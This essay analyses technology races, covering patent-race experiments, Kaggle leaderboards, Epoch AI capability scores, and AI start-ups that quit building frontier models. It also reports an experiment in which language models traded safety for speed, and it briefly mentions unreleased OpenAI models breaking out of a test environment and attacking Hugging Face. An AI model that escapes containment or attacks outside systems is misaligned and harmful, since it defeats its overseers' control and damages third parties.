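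At an interest rate of 0.3, paying for research indefinitely costs 0.8/0.3 = 2.67. A laggard two years behind gains 3.69 by catching up and then pacing, compared with stopping now and earning what it can from its existing technology. This gain exceeds the cost of research, so the laggard stays in the race. A laggard five years behind gains only 2.02, so it drops out, even though the leader is willing to wait for it.

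## Do laggards quit in experiments and industries

People who fall behind in laboratory races usually spend less than their rivals, but they don't give up as readily as the theory predicts. The evidence from industries is thinner, and in the disk drive industry the firms behind the leader innovated the most. Studies of public leaderboards come closest to testing the effect of visibility, because they compare contests where people can see their rivals' progress with contests where they can't.

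### Spending from behind

Harris and Vickers's 1987 model predicts that a leader outspends a laggard and that a widening gap leaves the leader almost in the position of a monopolist. *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the model with people who competed in rounds until one had won ten. Leaders spent no more than followers who weren't far behind, and wide gaps didn't produce anything like a monopoly. Level competitors spent more near the finish, as the model predicts, but investment rose with progress more generally, so the model may not explain the increase. Zizzo concluded that the experiment gave the theory only limited support.

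Zizzo's participants also had a limited budget, so those who stopped spending may have been discouraged or just short of money. *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments* (Mago, Sheremeta and Yates, 2013) avoided a limited budget because it makes people decide how to spread their money over the rounds as well as how to respond to a lead.

A more recent experiment fits the theory better. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired people at random, told each person both players' positions, and varied who started ahead and how far away the finish was. Average effort was highest when the two were level, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. This resembles the spending pattern in Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race. Kassab and Xie also found that people invested significantly more after a round in which knowledge had spilled over from their rival, which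 fits the idea that learning from a leader keeps a laggard in the race.

*Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) reports an experiment on races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, a small change in the rules can decide whether the two sides keep competing or one settles into a permanent lead, but the participants were much less sensitive to the rules. In most versions of the experiment, one side settled into the lead, and investment was highest when the rivals were close. According to the 2006 version of the paper, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races*, this pattern appeared in three of the four treatments, and people invested too much on average.

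Breitmoser and colleagues found that a taste for beating rivals explained little of this behaviour. They explain it with a model in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer when a mistake would lose them more. To see how such mistakes affect a dropout threshold, suppose the leader in the two-breakthrough race needs one more breakthrough, and the laggard's odds of staying are e^(5u), where u is its expected profit from staying to the end. The 5 is an illustrative value for how careful people might be.

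| Prize | Breakthroughs the laggard needs | Expected profit from staying | What theory predicts | Chance of staying, allowing for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 2 | 0.05 | Stays | 56% |
| 2.8 | 2 | −0.05 | Quits | 44% |
| 2.8 | 3 | −0.53 | Quits | 7% |

When the prize is cut from 3.2 to 2.8, the theory predicts that a laggard will switch from staying to quitting. People's behavior hardly changes, because a laggard loses little by staying at 2.8. If the laggard falls another breakthrough behind, staying loses ten times as much, and most people quit. Quitting therefore becomes gradually more common as the loss from staying grows, instead of jumping at a sharp threshold, so a laggard that stays when it is slightly behind is weak evidence against the theory.

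### One round behind

Mago and colleagues ran an experiment with a best-of-three contest, which is about the simplest race in which someone can fall behind. Two people chose how much to spend in each round, and whoever spent more was more likely to win it. The first to win two rounds received 100 francs of experimental money. Some treatments also had a prize of 25 francs for each round, and in one of those luck had more influence on who won. Their equations give these predictions for the second round, when one player is ahead.

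| Treatment | Leader spends | Laggard spends | Leader's chance of winning the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final prize only | 14.1 | 4.7 | 75% |
| Prize for each round | 22.0 | 13.2 | 63% |
| Prize for each round, more luck | 7.5 | 7.5 | 50% |

If the only prize is for winning the whole contest, the laggard should spend a third as much as the leader. If the laggard wins the second round, the players are level again and can expect to spend 25 each in the third, so drawing level is worth only 25. The leader has 75 at stake, the difference between winning the contest at once and having to play a third round. Leaving would not save the laggard any fixed cost, so it should slow down but not quit.

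Spending fitted these incentives. Prizes for winning individual rounds raised effort and, as in Konrad and Kovenock's theory, made contests less likely to end after two rounds. Giving luck a larger role lowered effort but also made a third round more likely. In theory, neither player has an advantage in the third round, so Mago and colleagues could test whether winning a round made people more confident. They found no sign that it did.

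Descamps, Ke and Page (2022) later ran a best-of-three contest in which people performed a task instead of choosing how much to spend. Early success did help people win again, and part of the reason seems to have been psychological. Both results may be right, since confidence probably matters more when performing a task than when choosing how much to spend. A research team's work involves some of both.

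Participants in Mago and colleagues' experiment spent significantly more than predicted, and some spent far more than others. Overspending is common in contest experiments and does not show that laggards refuse to give up. A laggard who expects it has less reason to continue. If both players spent 40 in the third round instead of 25, drawing level would be worth 10 to the laggard instead of 25, and the leader would have 90 at stake instead of 75.

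Mago and colleagues compare their results with a study by Malueg and Yates (2010) of tennis matches between equally skilled players, which also fitted the strategic explanation and found no sign of a psychological one. Tennis scores show who won each set but not how hard either player tried, so researchers have to infer effort. Laboratory experiments can measure it directly, although their stakes are small.

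### Taking risks when behind

A laggard in an AI race might cut safety instead of effort. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* with pairs of people recruited online, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Players could see each other's progress, past choices and accumulated risk.

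The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. Choosing Unsafe also earned more in every round, 2.4 points instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

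Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 56% when it was 60% and 56% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the two higher risks, and found no difference. Contrary to their expectations, participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, didn't predict their choices in the race. The 10% treatment was run later with a different mix of participants, 69% of whom were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. Part of the gap between those treatments could therefore reflect who took part, although nationality didn't significantly predict choices in the regressions.

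The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In the fullest regression, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after both players had chosen Safe would have had a 65% chance if the rival had chosen Unsafe instead.

The evidence on position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe had a 57% chance when one step behind and a 43% chance when one step ahead. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression leaves out the player's first move. Fernández Domingos and Han chose this analysis after seeing that their planned tests had failed.

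After a round in which both players chose Unsafe, the estimated effect reverses, and the same coefficients give the player one step behind a 45% chance of choosing Unsafe and the player one step ahead a 55% chance. In a simpler regression that assumes position always has the same effect, leaders are slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but the difference is not statistically significant. Position is hard to separate from habit in this game because a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. The winner has therefore always taken more risks than the loser, regardless of how either player felt about being behind.

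The rules also give laggards a reason to choose Unsafe other than catching up. Only winners and players who tie can suffer a setback, so someone who is certain to lose can collect the higher payments at no risk. By contrast, for a player certain to win a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, each Unsafe choice brings an immediate gain of 1.4 points but adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100, an expected loss of more than 10 points. Real developers face the consequences of their own accidents even if they come second, and a disaster could harm everyone, whereas a setback in this experiment hurts only the player who took the risk.

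Players also had no way to withdraw. They could concede by choosing Safe in every round, but they would lose 1.4 points a round by doing so, whereas a firm that drops out saves money. The experiment therefore shows how people trade safety for speed when they can't leave, as in the one-round safety models, but not how many would have left if they could.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), a group that includes both of the original experimenters, gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but it didn't respond to the race as people did. The rival's last move was by far the most useful predictor of a person's next choice, but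 one of the least useful for predicting GPT-5.4-nano's.

Some of the models provided few chances to study laggards. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was low and in almost none when it was high. Two copies of a model that behaves this way stay level, so neither becomes a laggard.

Pham and colleagues looked more closely at position in races with three to five players. In some of these races, the prompt included a sentence describing the company executive's attitude to risk. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices, counting players tied for first as leaders.

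| Model and prompt | Leader | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking executive | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 84% | 85% | 87% |

In the first row, GPT-5-nano takes more risks when it is behind, as the human study suggests, but in the second it takes more when it is ahead. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal occurs because a copy that happens to choose Unsafe more often will usually be in the lead. The same effect would tend to hide some of the difference between leaders and laggards in the first row. Position makes very little difference to how much risk GPT-5.4-nano takes.

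The prompt had a much larger effect than position. Across the six-step range of descriptions that Pham and colleagues tried, changing the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how a model would behave under different instructions.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. When Pham and colleagues tested a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Other models may do better, but recalling the rules doesn't show that a model can work out whether it is behind.

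### Followers in disk drives and drugs

Companies have more at stake than experimental subjects, and they can leave the industry. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) studied makers of hard disk drives between 1971 and 1988. Data density gives a common measure of technical progress in drives, and rivals could see it in each other's products. The firms that trailed the leader were the most likely to innovate.

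This counts against both epsilon-preemption and the milder prediction that a leader works harder than its followers. It better fits Doraszelski's model, in which a leader can ease off because it already knows a lot. But unlike the loser of a patent race, a firm that came second with one generation of disk drives could still sell them and try again with the next. A study of innovation among active producers also provides little evidence about the firms that gave up, since firms that have left the industry don't introduce better drives.

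Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing to Invest?*, looked for races among ten large drug companies, using the companies' internal records of individual research programmes. If the companies were racing, a change in one company's spending should have led its rivals to change theirs. After allowing for scientific developments that affected every company, they found only a weak connection between one company's investment and another's. A company's research was more productive when its rivals' research was going well, which suggests that the companies were learning from one another.

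Drug companies often sell competing treatments for the same disease, so second place can be profitable there too. A large company can also keep a programme running for reasons largely unrelated to any one rival, such as its scientists' skills or the cost of rebuilding a team. The study covers how much these companies invested, and it is weaker evidence about when a small company with one project would quit.

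In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studies whether drug developers quit their own projects after a competitor's project fails. He compares projects exposed to such news with similar projects that weren't. When the failed drug was aimed at the same market and used the same technology, firms became more than twice as likely to end their own projects.

The bad news about the science therefore outweighed the benefit of having one fewer competitor, at least for closely related drugs. A firm that quits after a rival's failure has often just moved up a place in the race. This pattern fits Moscarini and Squintani's model, in which one firm's exit can make the other leave too.

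### Turning the leaderboard on and off

None of these studies changes what competitors can see. A leaderboard shows them their rivals' scores, which in theory can either discourage a laggard or encourage one. Suppose a contestant has a score of 0.2 and can make one more attempt, which is equally likely to produce any score between 0 and 1. Her rival has finished, with a score that is also equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and the prize is 10.

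If she can't see the rival's score, another attempt raises her chance of winning from 20% to 52%, a gain worth 3.2. She makes the attempt if it costs 3 and stops if it costs 4. With a leaderboard, her decision depends on the score she sees.

| Cost of an attempt | Without a leaderboard | With a leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Always tries | Tries if the rival's score is between 0.2 and 0.7 |
| 4 | Never tries | Tries if the rival's score is between 0.2 and 0.6 |

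At a cost of 3, the leaderboard halves the number of attempts, because she doesn't try when she can see that the rival is too far ahead to catch or that she has already won. At a cost of 4, she would give up without the leaderboard, but with it she tries 40% of the time because she can see that the rival is within reach. Whether a leaderboard increases total effort depends on which case is more common.

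*Public Leaderboard Feedback in Innovation Contests* (2019) examines a longer version of this problem, in which two people take turns deciding whether to pay for another attempt. In equilibrium, the follower is more likely to continue than the leader, and both try less as the leading score rises. In a contest with a fixed end date, the leaderboard lowers total effort and the quality of the winning result. A laboratory experiment largely supported these predictions.

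In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2021) reach a more favourable conclusion about leaderboards, using data from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. Kaggle's contests normally have a public leaderboard, so they couldn't just compare them with contests that had none. Instead, they estimated a model in which each participant repeatedly decides whether to work on another submission or quit, weighing the effort against the chance of beating the displayed scores. They then used the estimates to simulate the same contests with the scores hidden.

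The model separates discouragement from encouragement by tracking how each participant responds to a particular gap. Some participants see a high score at the top and quit, while others see that they are close and keep working. On average, the encouragement was stronger, and the leaderboard improved contest results. Lemus and Marshall also ran student competitions with and without a leaderboard, so the conclusion rests on experiments as well as simulations.

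The disagreement with the laboratory study isn't surprising, since the balance between the two effects depends on costs, prizes and how spread out the scores are. Kaggle's leaderboard gives only a rough picture of who is ahead. It scores each entry on part of the test data, and the rest decides the winner, so a participant slightly behind on the leaderboard may be ahead. People may also enter these contests to learn or to build a reputation, which gives a laggard a reason to continue even with little hope of the prize. And a participant who stops submitting can easily come back the following week, whereas a company that has dismissed its research team would have to build another.

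## What AI developers can see of each other's lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one public score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. An AI company can use these scores to estimate roughly how far behind its rivals it is. However, the scores only cover models that outsiders have been able to test, and rivals may be using better ones internally.

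### What rivals can look up

Developers reveal the most about their lead when they release a model. Rivals can then buy access to it, run their own tests and compare its price with those of their own models. Some developers reveal even more by publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Prices are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an analysis from January 2025 of how R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. A gap like that could mean that one company had found a cheaper method, or that the other was charging a large markup.

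Developers can see roughly what their rivals build and spend. Satellite images show data centres, and publicly traded companies report their capital spending, but neither shows how computing is divided between developing new models and serving customers. Outsiders therefore have to estimate how much computing a particular model took to train. In a table from May 2026, Epoch AI rates its estimate for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 as "likely" and its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as "speculative". The table has no figure for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6.

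### How long a visible lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with models holding it for a median of about seven weeks.

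These figures are for individual models, and a company's new model often takes the lead from its own older one. In eight of the 17 changes in Epoch's table, OpenAI replaced its own model. The other nine moved the lead from one company to another. The next table shows each company's total time in the lead, from the release of GPT-4 until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026.

| Company | Spells in the lead | Total time | Longest spell |
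|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 34 months | 12 months |
| Anthropic | 2 | 4 months | 12 weeks |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |

OpenAI led 86% of the time. It lost the lead four times before June 2026 and regained it within 12 weeks each time. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of lead between companies up to November 2026, though it may count them differently.

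Some of these changes may not be real. Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model by 0.8 points, but each score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. In eight of the nine changes between companies, the new leader's score was within the margin of error of the old one's. A company that has just lost the top place often can't be sure it is behind.

Companies further back can be more certain of their position. This table shows the best model each of several companies had released by the start of August 2026. The last column converts the gap into time at 14 points a year, the rate at which the top score has risen since September 2024.

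| Company | Score | Points behind | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 0.8 | 3 weeks |
| Moonshot | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4 months |
| Alibaba | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5 months |
| Google DeepMind | 154.6 | 7.9 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek | 154.4 | 8.1 | 7 months |
| Meta | 154.3 | 8.2 | 7 months |
| xAI | 153.9 | 8.6 | 7 months |

Leapfrogging explains why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would stay in the race, because each has overtaken a leader and could reasonably expect to again. It explains less well why the others stay, since none of them has ever had the top score. xAI's Grok 4 came closest, within 0.6 points of it in July 2025. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Under epsilon-preemption, companies that far behind would have quit long ago. They may stay because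 they can copy some of the leader's work, because they earn money along the way, or because coming second is worth enough.

### What anyone can download

The value of being second depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Epoch estimated the lag at about three months in October 2025, and at four months, or 8 points, for January to May 2026. A company selling access to a model that is further behind than that competes with better models its customers can download. It could give up its own research and build on one of those models instead.

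The lag is longer in some fields. In September 2026, Epoch found that open-weight models were about seven months behind at judging photographs of furniture assembly. In October, it put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The overall figure may also be too low, because there is some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively for benchmarks.

A lag measures how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of a threshold that OpenAI's o1-preview passed in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed 4.3 months later. A company deciding whether to quit needs to know how long it will take to reach the leader's current position, which it can only forecast. At 14 points a year, closing an 8-point gap would take about seven months, compared with the four-month lag that Epoch measured looking back, and would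 only bring the company to where the leader is today.

### Models that rivals can't see

A company can have at least a working version of a model months before it releases one. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. In between, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Epoch's index and held it for 16 days before o3 overtook it. OpenAI had announced o3 more than three months before Google's lead began, although it may have improved the model in the meantime.

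In that case rivals at least knew that o3 existed. They may know less about a model a company shares only with selected partners. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, the company's partners were already using the model to find and fix bugs.

Fudenberg and Koh cite METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 as evidence of the gap between internal and deployed capability. The report was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, and it covered February and March. METR ran a second exercise from August to October.

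Hidden models matter to a laggard only if its rivals hold theirs back for longer, or less long, than it does. If all the companies are improving at the same rate, then

real lead = visible lead + leader's release delay − laggard's release delay.

Suppose the visible lead is four months. If both companies release their models three months after finishing them, the real lead is also four months. If the leader waits six months and the laggard waits one, the real lead is nine months. If the leader waits one month and the laggard waits six, the supposed laggard is a month ahead. Each company knows its own delay but has to guess the other's.

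In August 2026, for example, Google DeepMind's best released model dated from February. A rival looking only at the scores couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had fallen behind or was withholding a better model.

### How long a private speed-up could stay hidden

A company that waits a few months to reveal its work hides only the most recent part of it. Similarly, firms in the model by Fudenberg and colleagues hide only their latest effort, so rivals close behind keep competing and those far behind quit.

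A hidden lead could last much longer if a company used AI to speed up its own research. IFP, a Washington think tank, warns in a 2026 report that this could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it offers the public. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have said they expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. A simple forecast by METR is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

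It is unclear whether any company has sped up much so far. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests show its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but that Epoch's independent scores showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The most striking results also come from the companies. In one Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time.

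The disagreement about trends may last a while, because a speed-up takes time to show in the scores. Suppose one company's research becomes 50% faster, so that its models improve by 21 points a year instead of 14. The extra 7 points a year would take about five months to exceed the 3-point margin of error. If the company also releases its models three months after finishing them, a rival would wait about eight months for a clear sign. By then, the company would be about four months ahead of its old pace. If its research doubled in speed, the sign would come after about five and a half months, but the company would already be about five and a half months ahead of its old pace. Looking at several models together would shorten the wait somewhat.

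This assumes that the company keeps releasing its best work. If it released models at the old rate and kept the rest private, the scores would not show what it had held back, but the company would lose the income that better products could bring.

A lasting private lead would make AI development more like the hidden two-breakthrough race, where laggards quit because of their own lack of progress, regardless of what the leader has just achieved. A laggard making steady progress might therefore stay in long after it had lost any real chance of winning. The frequent changes at the top of Epoch's index don't rule out a lasting private lead, because they are changes among released models.

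### A score is not a distance to the prize

In the three-step race, both firms knew how many steps were left. AI companies don't know this, because nobody has defined the finish. It might be the first system that can do all AI research without people, a dominant share of the market, or an advantage in something narrower, such as cyber operations. Epoch's index measures how far a model has come, but a laggard also needs to know how much of the race is left.

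Suppose a laggard is 8 points behind the leader. If the finish is 10 points beyond the leader, the laggard must gain 18 points while the leader gains 10, so it has to improve 80% faster to tie. If the finish is 100 points beyond the leader, the laggard has to improve only 8% faster. Two companies that see the same gap could therefore make opposite decisions without either making a mistake.

The scale is also partly arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and fits all other scores relative to those two. Equal gaps are meant to represent equal differences in capability, but Epoch warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the score. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a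 50% success rate. On that basis, a model 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long. That advantage could be small or decisive, depending on whether the prize requires those longer tasks.

Scores can also change after a model's release, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results come in. In its May 2026 table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 4.2 points ahead of Meta's Muse Spark. In a later edition that includes models from August, the gap between the same two models is 9.2 points. At 14 points a year, the recalculation alone increased Meta's estimated lag from under four months to nearly eight. A developer that quits whenever it is more than six months behind would have stayed in the race under the first estimate but dropped out under the second.

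A single score also hides differences between fields. Epoch notes that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its field. A company aiming for a narrow prize could therefore be closer to winning than its index ranking suggests.

### Who learns from disclosure

Outside evaluators see some models before rivals do, but they usually publish their reports too late to reveal a hidden lead. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates METR's reports on o1-preview, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 to the day OpenAI released each model. But the report on GPT-5.6 Sol is dated 13 days before the release date that Epoch gives.

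Even an evaluator with early access may not see the finished model. According to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the early version of Claude Mythos Preview that the UK's AI Security Institute first reviewed differed substantially in ability from the final one.

METR now proposes to look inside companies more broadly, examining how they handle incidents involving their internal models, whether their AI agents could do serious harm unnoticed, and how much automation is speeding up their research. A lagging developer would most want to know the last of these about its rivals.

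How much a lagging company would learn depends on how METR reports its findings. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company separately and then combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. Suppose such an assessment revealed that one unnamed company had doubled its research speed. In a race between two companies, the slower one would know that the company was its rival. In a race between five, each of the other four would learn that it had a faster rival, but not which one, or whether that rival was ahead of it or only catching up.

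Disclosure laws raise the same issue, because anything public reaches rivals as well as regulators. IFP recommends that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research and to report incidents. It also wants companies to publish information on how far automation has gone. An incident report can reveal an unannounced capability. In July 2026, for example, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When the news came out, OpenAI's competitors learned something about what those models could do.

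Rivals would learn nothing from a confidential report to a government agency unless it leaked. Such a report may be enough for a regulator concerned about accidents, but it wouldn't give companies the assurance they need to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an evaluator inside one company makes pacing easier only because the other company learns what the evaluator finds. Public figures on research speed would help more with pacing, but laggards would also learn how far behind they were. As in the earlier models, they could then quit, work harder or take more risks.

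## Which AI developers have withdrawn

Between March 2024 and January 2025, five AI start-ups that had been building their own models changed course, and most of them blamed the cost of training. Apple, which had plenty of money, announced in January 2026 that it would base its next models on Google's. All six stayed in business by moving to narrower markets or building on other companies' models, so their exits were less complete than those in the theory.

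| Company | Date | What it gave up | What it turned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | Its focus on consumers | AI for large companies |
| Adept | June 2024 | Its plan to build general intelligence | AI agents for businesses |
| Character.AI | August 2024 | Its own language models | Chatbots built on open-weight models |
| Aleph Alpha | August 2024 | Competing on language models | Software that helps companies and governments use AI |
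| 01.AI | December 2024 to January 2025 | Training the largest models | Smaller models and products built on DeepSeek's |
| Apple | January 2026 | Relying on its own technology for its next models | Models based on Google's Gemini |

### Leaving because of the cost

Adept gave the plainest financial explanation. It said in a blog post, quoted by GeekWire, that its original plan would have required "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models", the large general models on which companies build products. It had already raised more than $410 million, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). Amazon hired its chief executive and, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Wyden urging regulators to investigate the deal, close to two thirds of its staff.

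Character.AI trained its own models until Google hired its founders and licensed its technology. Dominic Perella, who took over as interim chief executive, said that training frontier models had become "insanely expensive" and very hard for a start-up to finance, according to EM360Tech. Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal* reports that he named better-funded competitors as the reason for largely abandoning the race. A later chief executive told Wired that the company had also dropped its aim of building artificial general intelligence, according to Futurism.

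Lack of money is a weaker explanation for Inflection's withdrawal. The company had raised more than $1.5 billion when Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff, according to Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024). The new chief executive, Sean White, told Tech Brew (2025) that the change of strategy began when he arrived. Inflection may therefore have dropped its original plan because it lost its team, whatever its position in the race.

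These companies did much better than the firms in the older models, which get nothing for quitting. Microsoft paid Inflection roughly $650 million, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that Character.AI's investors received about two and a half times the share price of its last funding round. Payments like these can persuade a laggard to leave a race it would otherwise stay in. In the two-breakthrough race with a prize of 3.2, a laggard expects to gain 0.05 by staying, while its exit is worth 0.55 to the leader. Any payment between those amounts leaves both better off.

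The buyers weren't necessarily leaders, though. Reuters described Amazon as trying to overcome a reputation for being behind, so when Adept's team left for Amazon, Adept's exit may have strengthened another lagging developer.

It is hard to tell whether a start-up quit because it ran short of money or because it fell behind, since its investors can see the gap too. If they think it has little chance of winning, they stop funding it, and the company reports that it couldn't raise enough. But a higher cost can also drive out a company whose position hasn't changed. In the first example of the continue-or-quit rule, where another year of work was worth 40, the firm should quit if the cost of that year rises from 30 to 45.

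Rising costs could also explain why the start-ups left so close together, since every company in the industry could see that training was becoming more expensive. Moscarini and Squintani would instead treat simultaneous exits by very different firms as a sign of private information.

Aleph Alpha and Mistral are worth comparing because they had similar opportunities. In late 2023, Germany's Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million in new investment, and a month later its French rival Mistral raised €385 million. By June 2024, Mistral had raised more money, reached a valuation of $6 billion and released several new models, according to Fortune (2024). Aleph Alpha changed its strategy that August, and Bloomberg's *The Rise and Pivot of Germany’s One-Time AI Champion* (2024) described the company as leaving the race.

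Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that a European language model didn't justify the investment, as The Decoder reports, which is a judgement about what the model would be worth as well as what it would cost. He later added that his company couldn't compete with OpenAI on spending, according to heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha*. Mistral stayed in the race despite a smaller initial round, so initial funding doesn't explain why Aleph Alpha withdrew and Mistral didn't. Mistral's later fundraising might, but investors may have kept funding it because they already thought it had better prospects.

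### When another company's model is good enough

Of these companies, 01.AI came closest to stating a dropout threshold. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in an interview carried by Longport that no company should be obsessed with pre-training once its results no longer beat open-source models. (Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data.) This threshold is easy to check, since anyone can download an open model and compare.

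01.AI wasn't obviously far behind. In October 2024, TMTPost (2024) discussed a claim that its model ranked sixth in the world, and Lee said that China's six leading model start-ups would have no trouble with financing or chips if they had the talent and determination. By mid-December, 01.AI had laid off its entire pre-training team, according to a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, summarised by TechNode (2025). Lee denied selling the team to Alibaba. In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, he described a joint laboratory led by Alibaba and said that buying more chips to train large models was no way for a start-up to survive.

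Lack of money and the quality of free models could both help explain 01.AI's withdrawal. The company had revenue of only about $14 million in 2024 and, as The Decoder reports, had yet to make a profit. If 36Kr's date is right, DeepSeek's R1 can't have caused the original decision, because it came out the following month, but it did give 01.AI a model to build on afterwards. Lee's confidence in October suggests that a company's public statements are a poor guide to whether it is about to withdraw. A start-up that admits to doubts may lose the investors and staff it needs to continue.

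Apple's choice is harder to attribute to money, and its stated reason was a gap in capability. Google (2026) and Apple said in a joint statement that Apple had judged Google's technology "the most capable foundation" for its own models. Apple had planned to pay about $1 billion a year, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026). The deal doesn't show that Apple has stopped its own research, and AppleInsider (2026) disputes the view that Apple has ceded its voice assistant, Siri, to Google. Apple also wasn't selling a frontier model of its own, so this is at most a partial withdrawal.

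A company that builds on a rival's model can lose access to it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end the coding tool Cursor's access to its models in November, after Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor's maker. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. The immediate damage was small, since OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Character.AI and 01.AI avoided this risk by using models they can download and keep. They can also keep copying frontier progress after leaving the race, which makes quitting more attractive, as in the earlier imitation example.

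### Why others stayed

Meta and xAI were both about seven months behind the leader on Epoch's index in August 2026, and neither has withdrawn. Each has a wealthy owner or parent business. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in 2026, bought Cursor's maker for $60 billion, about 40 times what Inflection had raised in total. Meta replaced its Llama 4 models with Muse Spark in April 2026, according to Axios, and kept developing the Muse line.

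A wealthy developer that has fallen behind can afford to keep competing but may have no reason to. Apple could have afforded to continue on its own but chose Google's models. Meta may value its own models more because it can put them into its own products. Even a second-best model can be useful there, and no rival can cut off Meta's access to it. Meta plans to start selling a small device built around its Muse assistant in December, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*.

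Revenue earned during the race also helps, but it doesn't cover costs even for OpenAI, one of the leaders. Gulf News reports that OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $11.6 billion. A laggard with much smaller sales would need another reason to stay, such as a large prize or an owner willing to wait.

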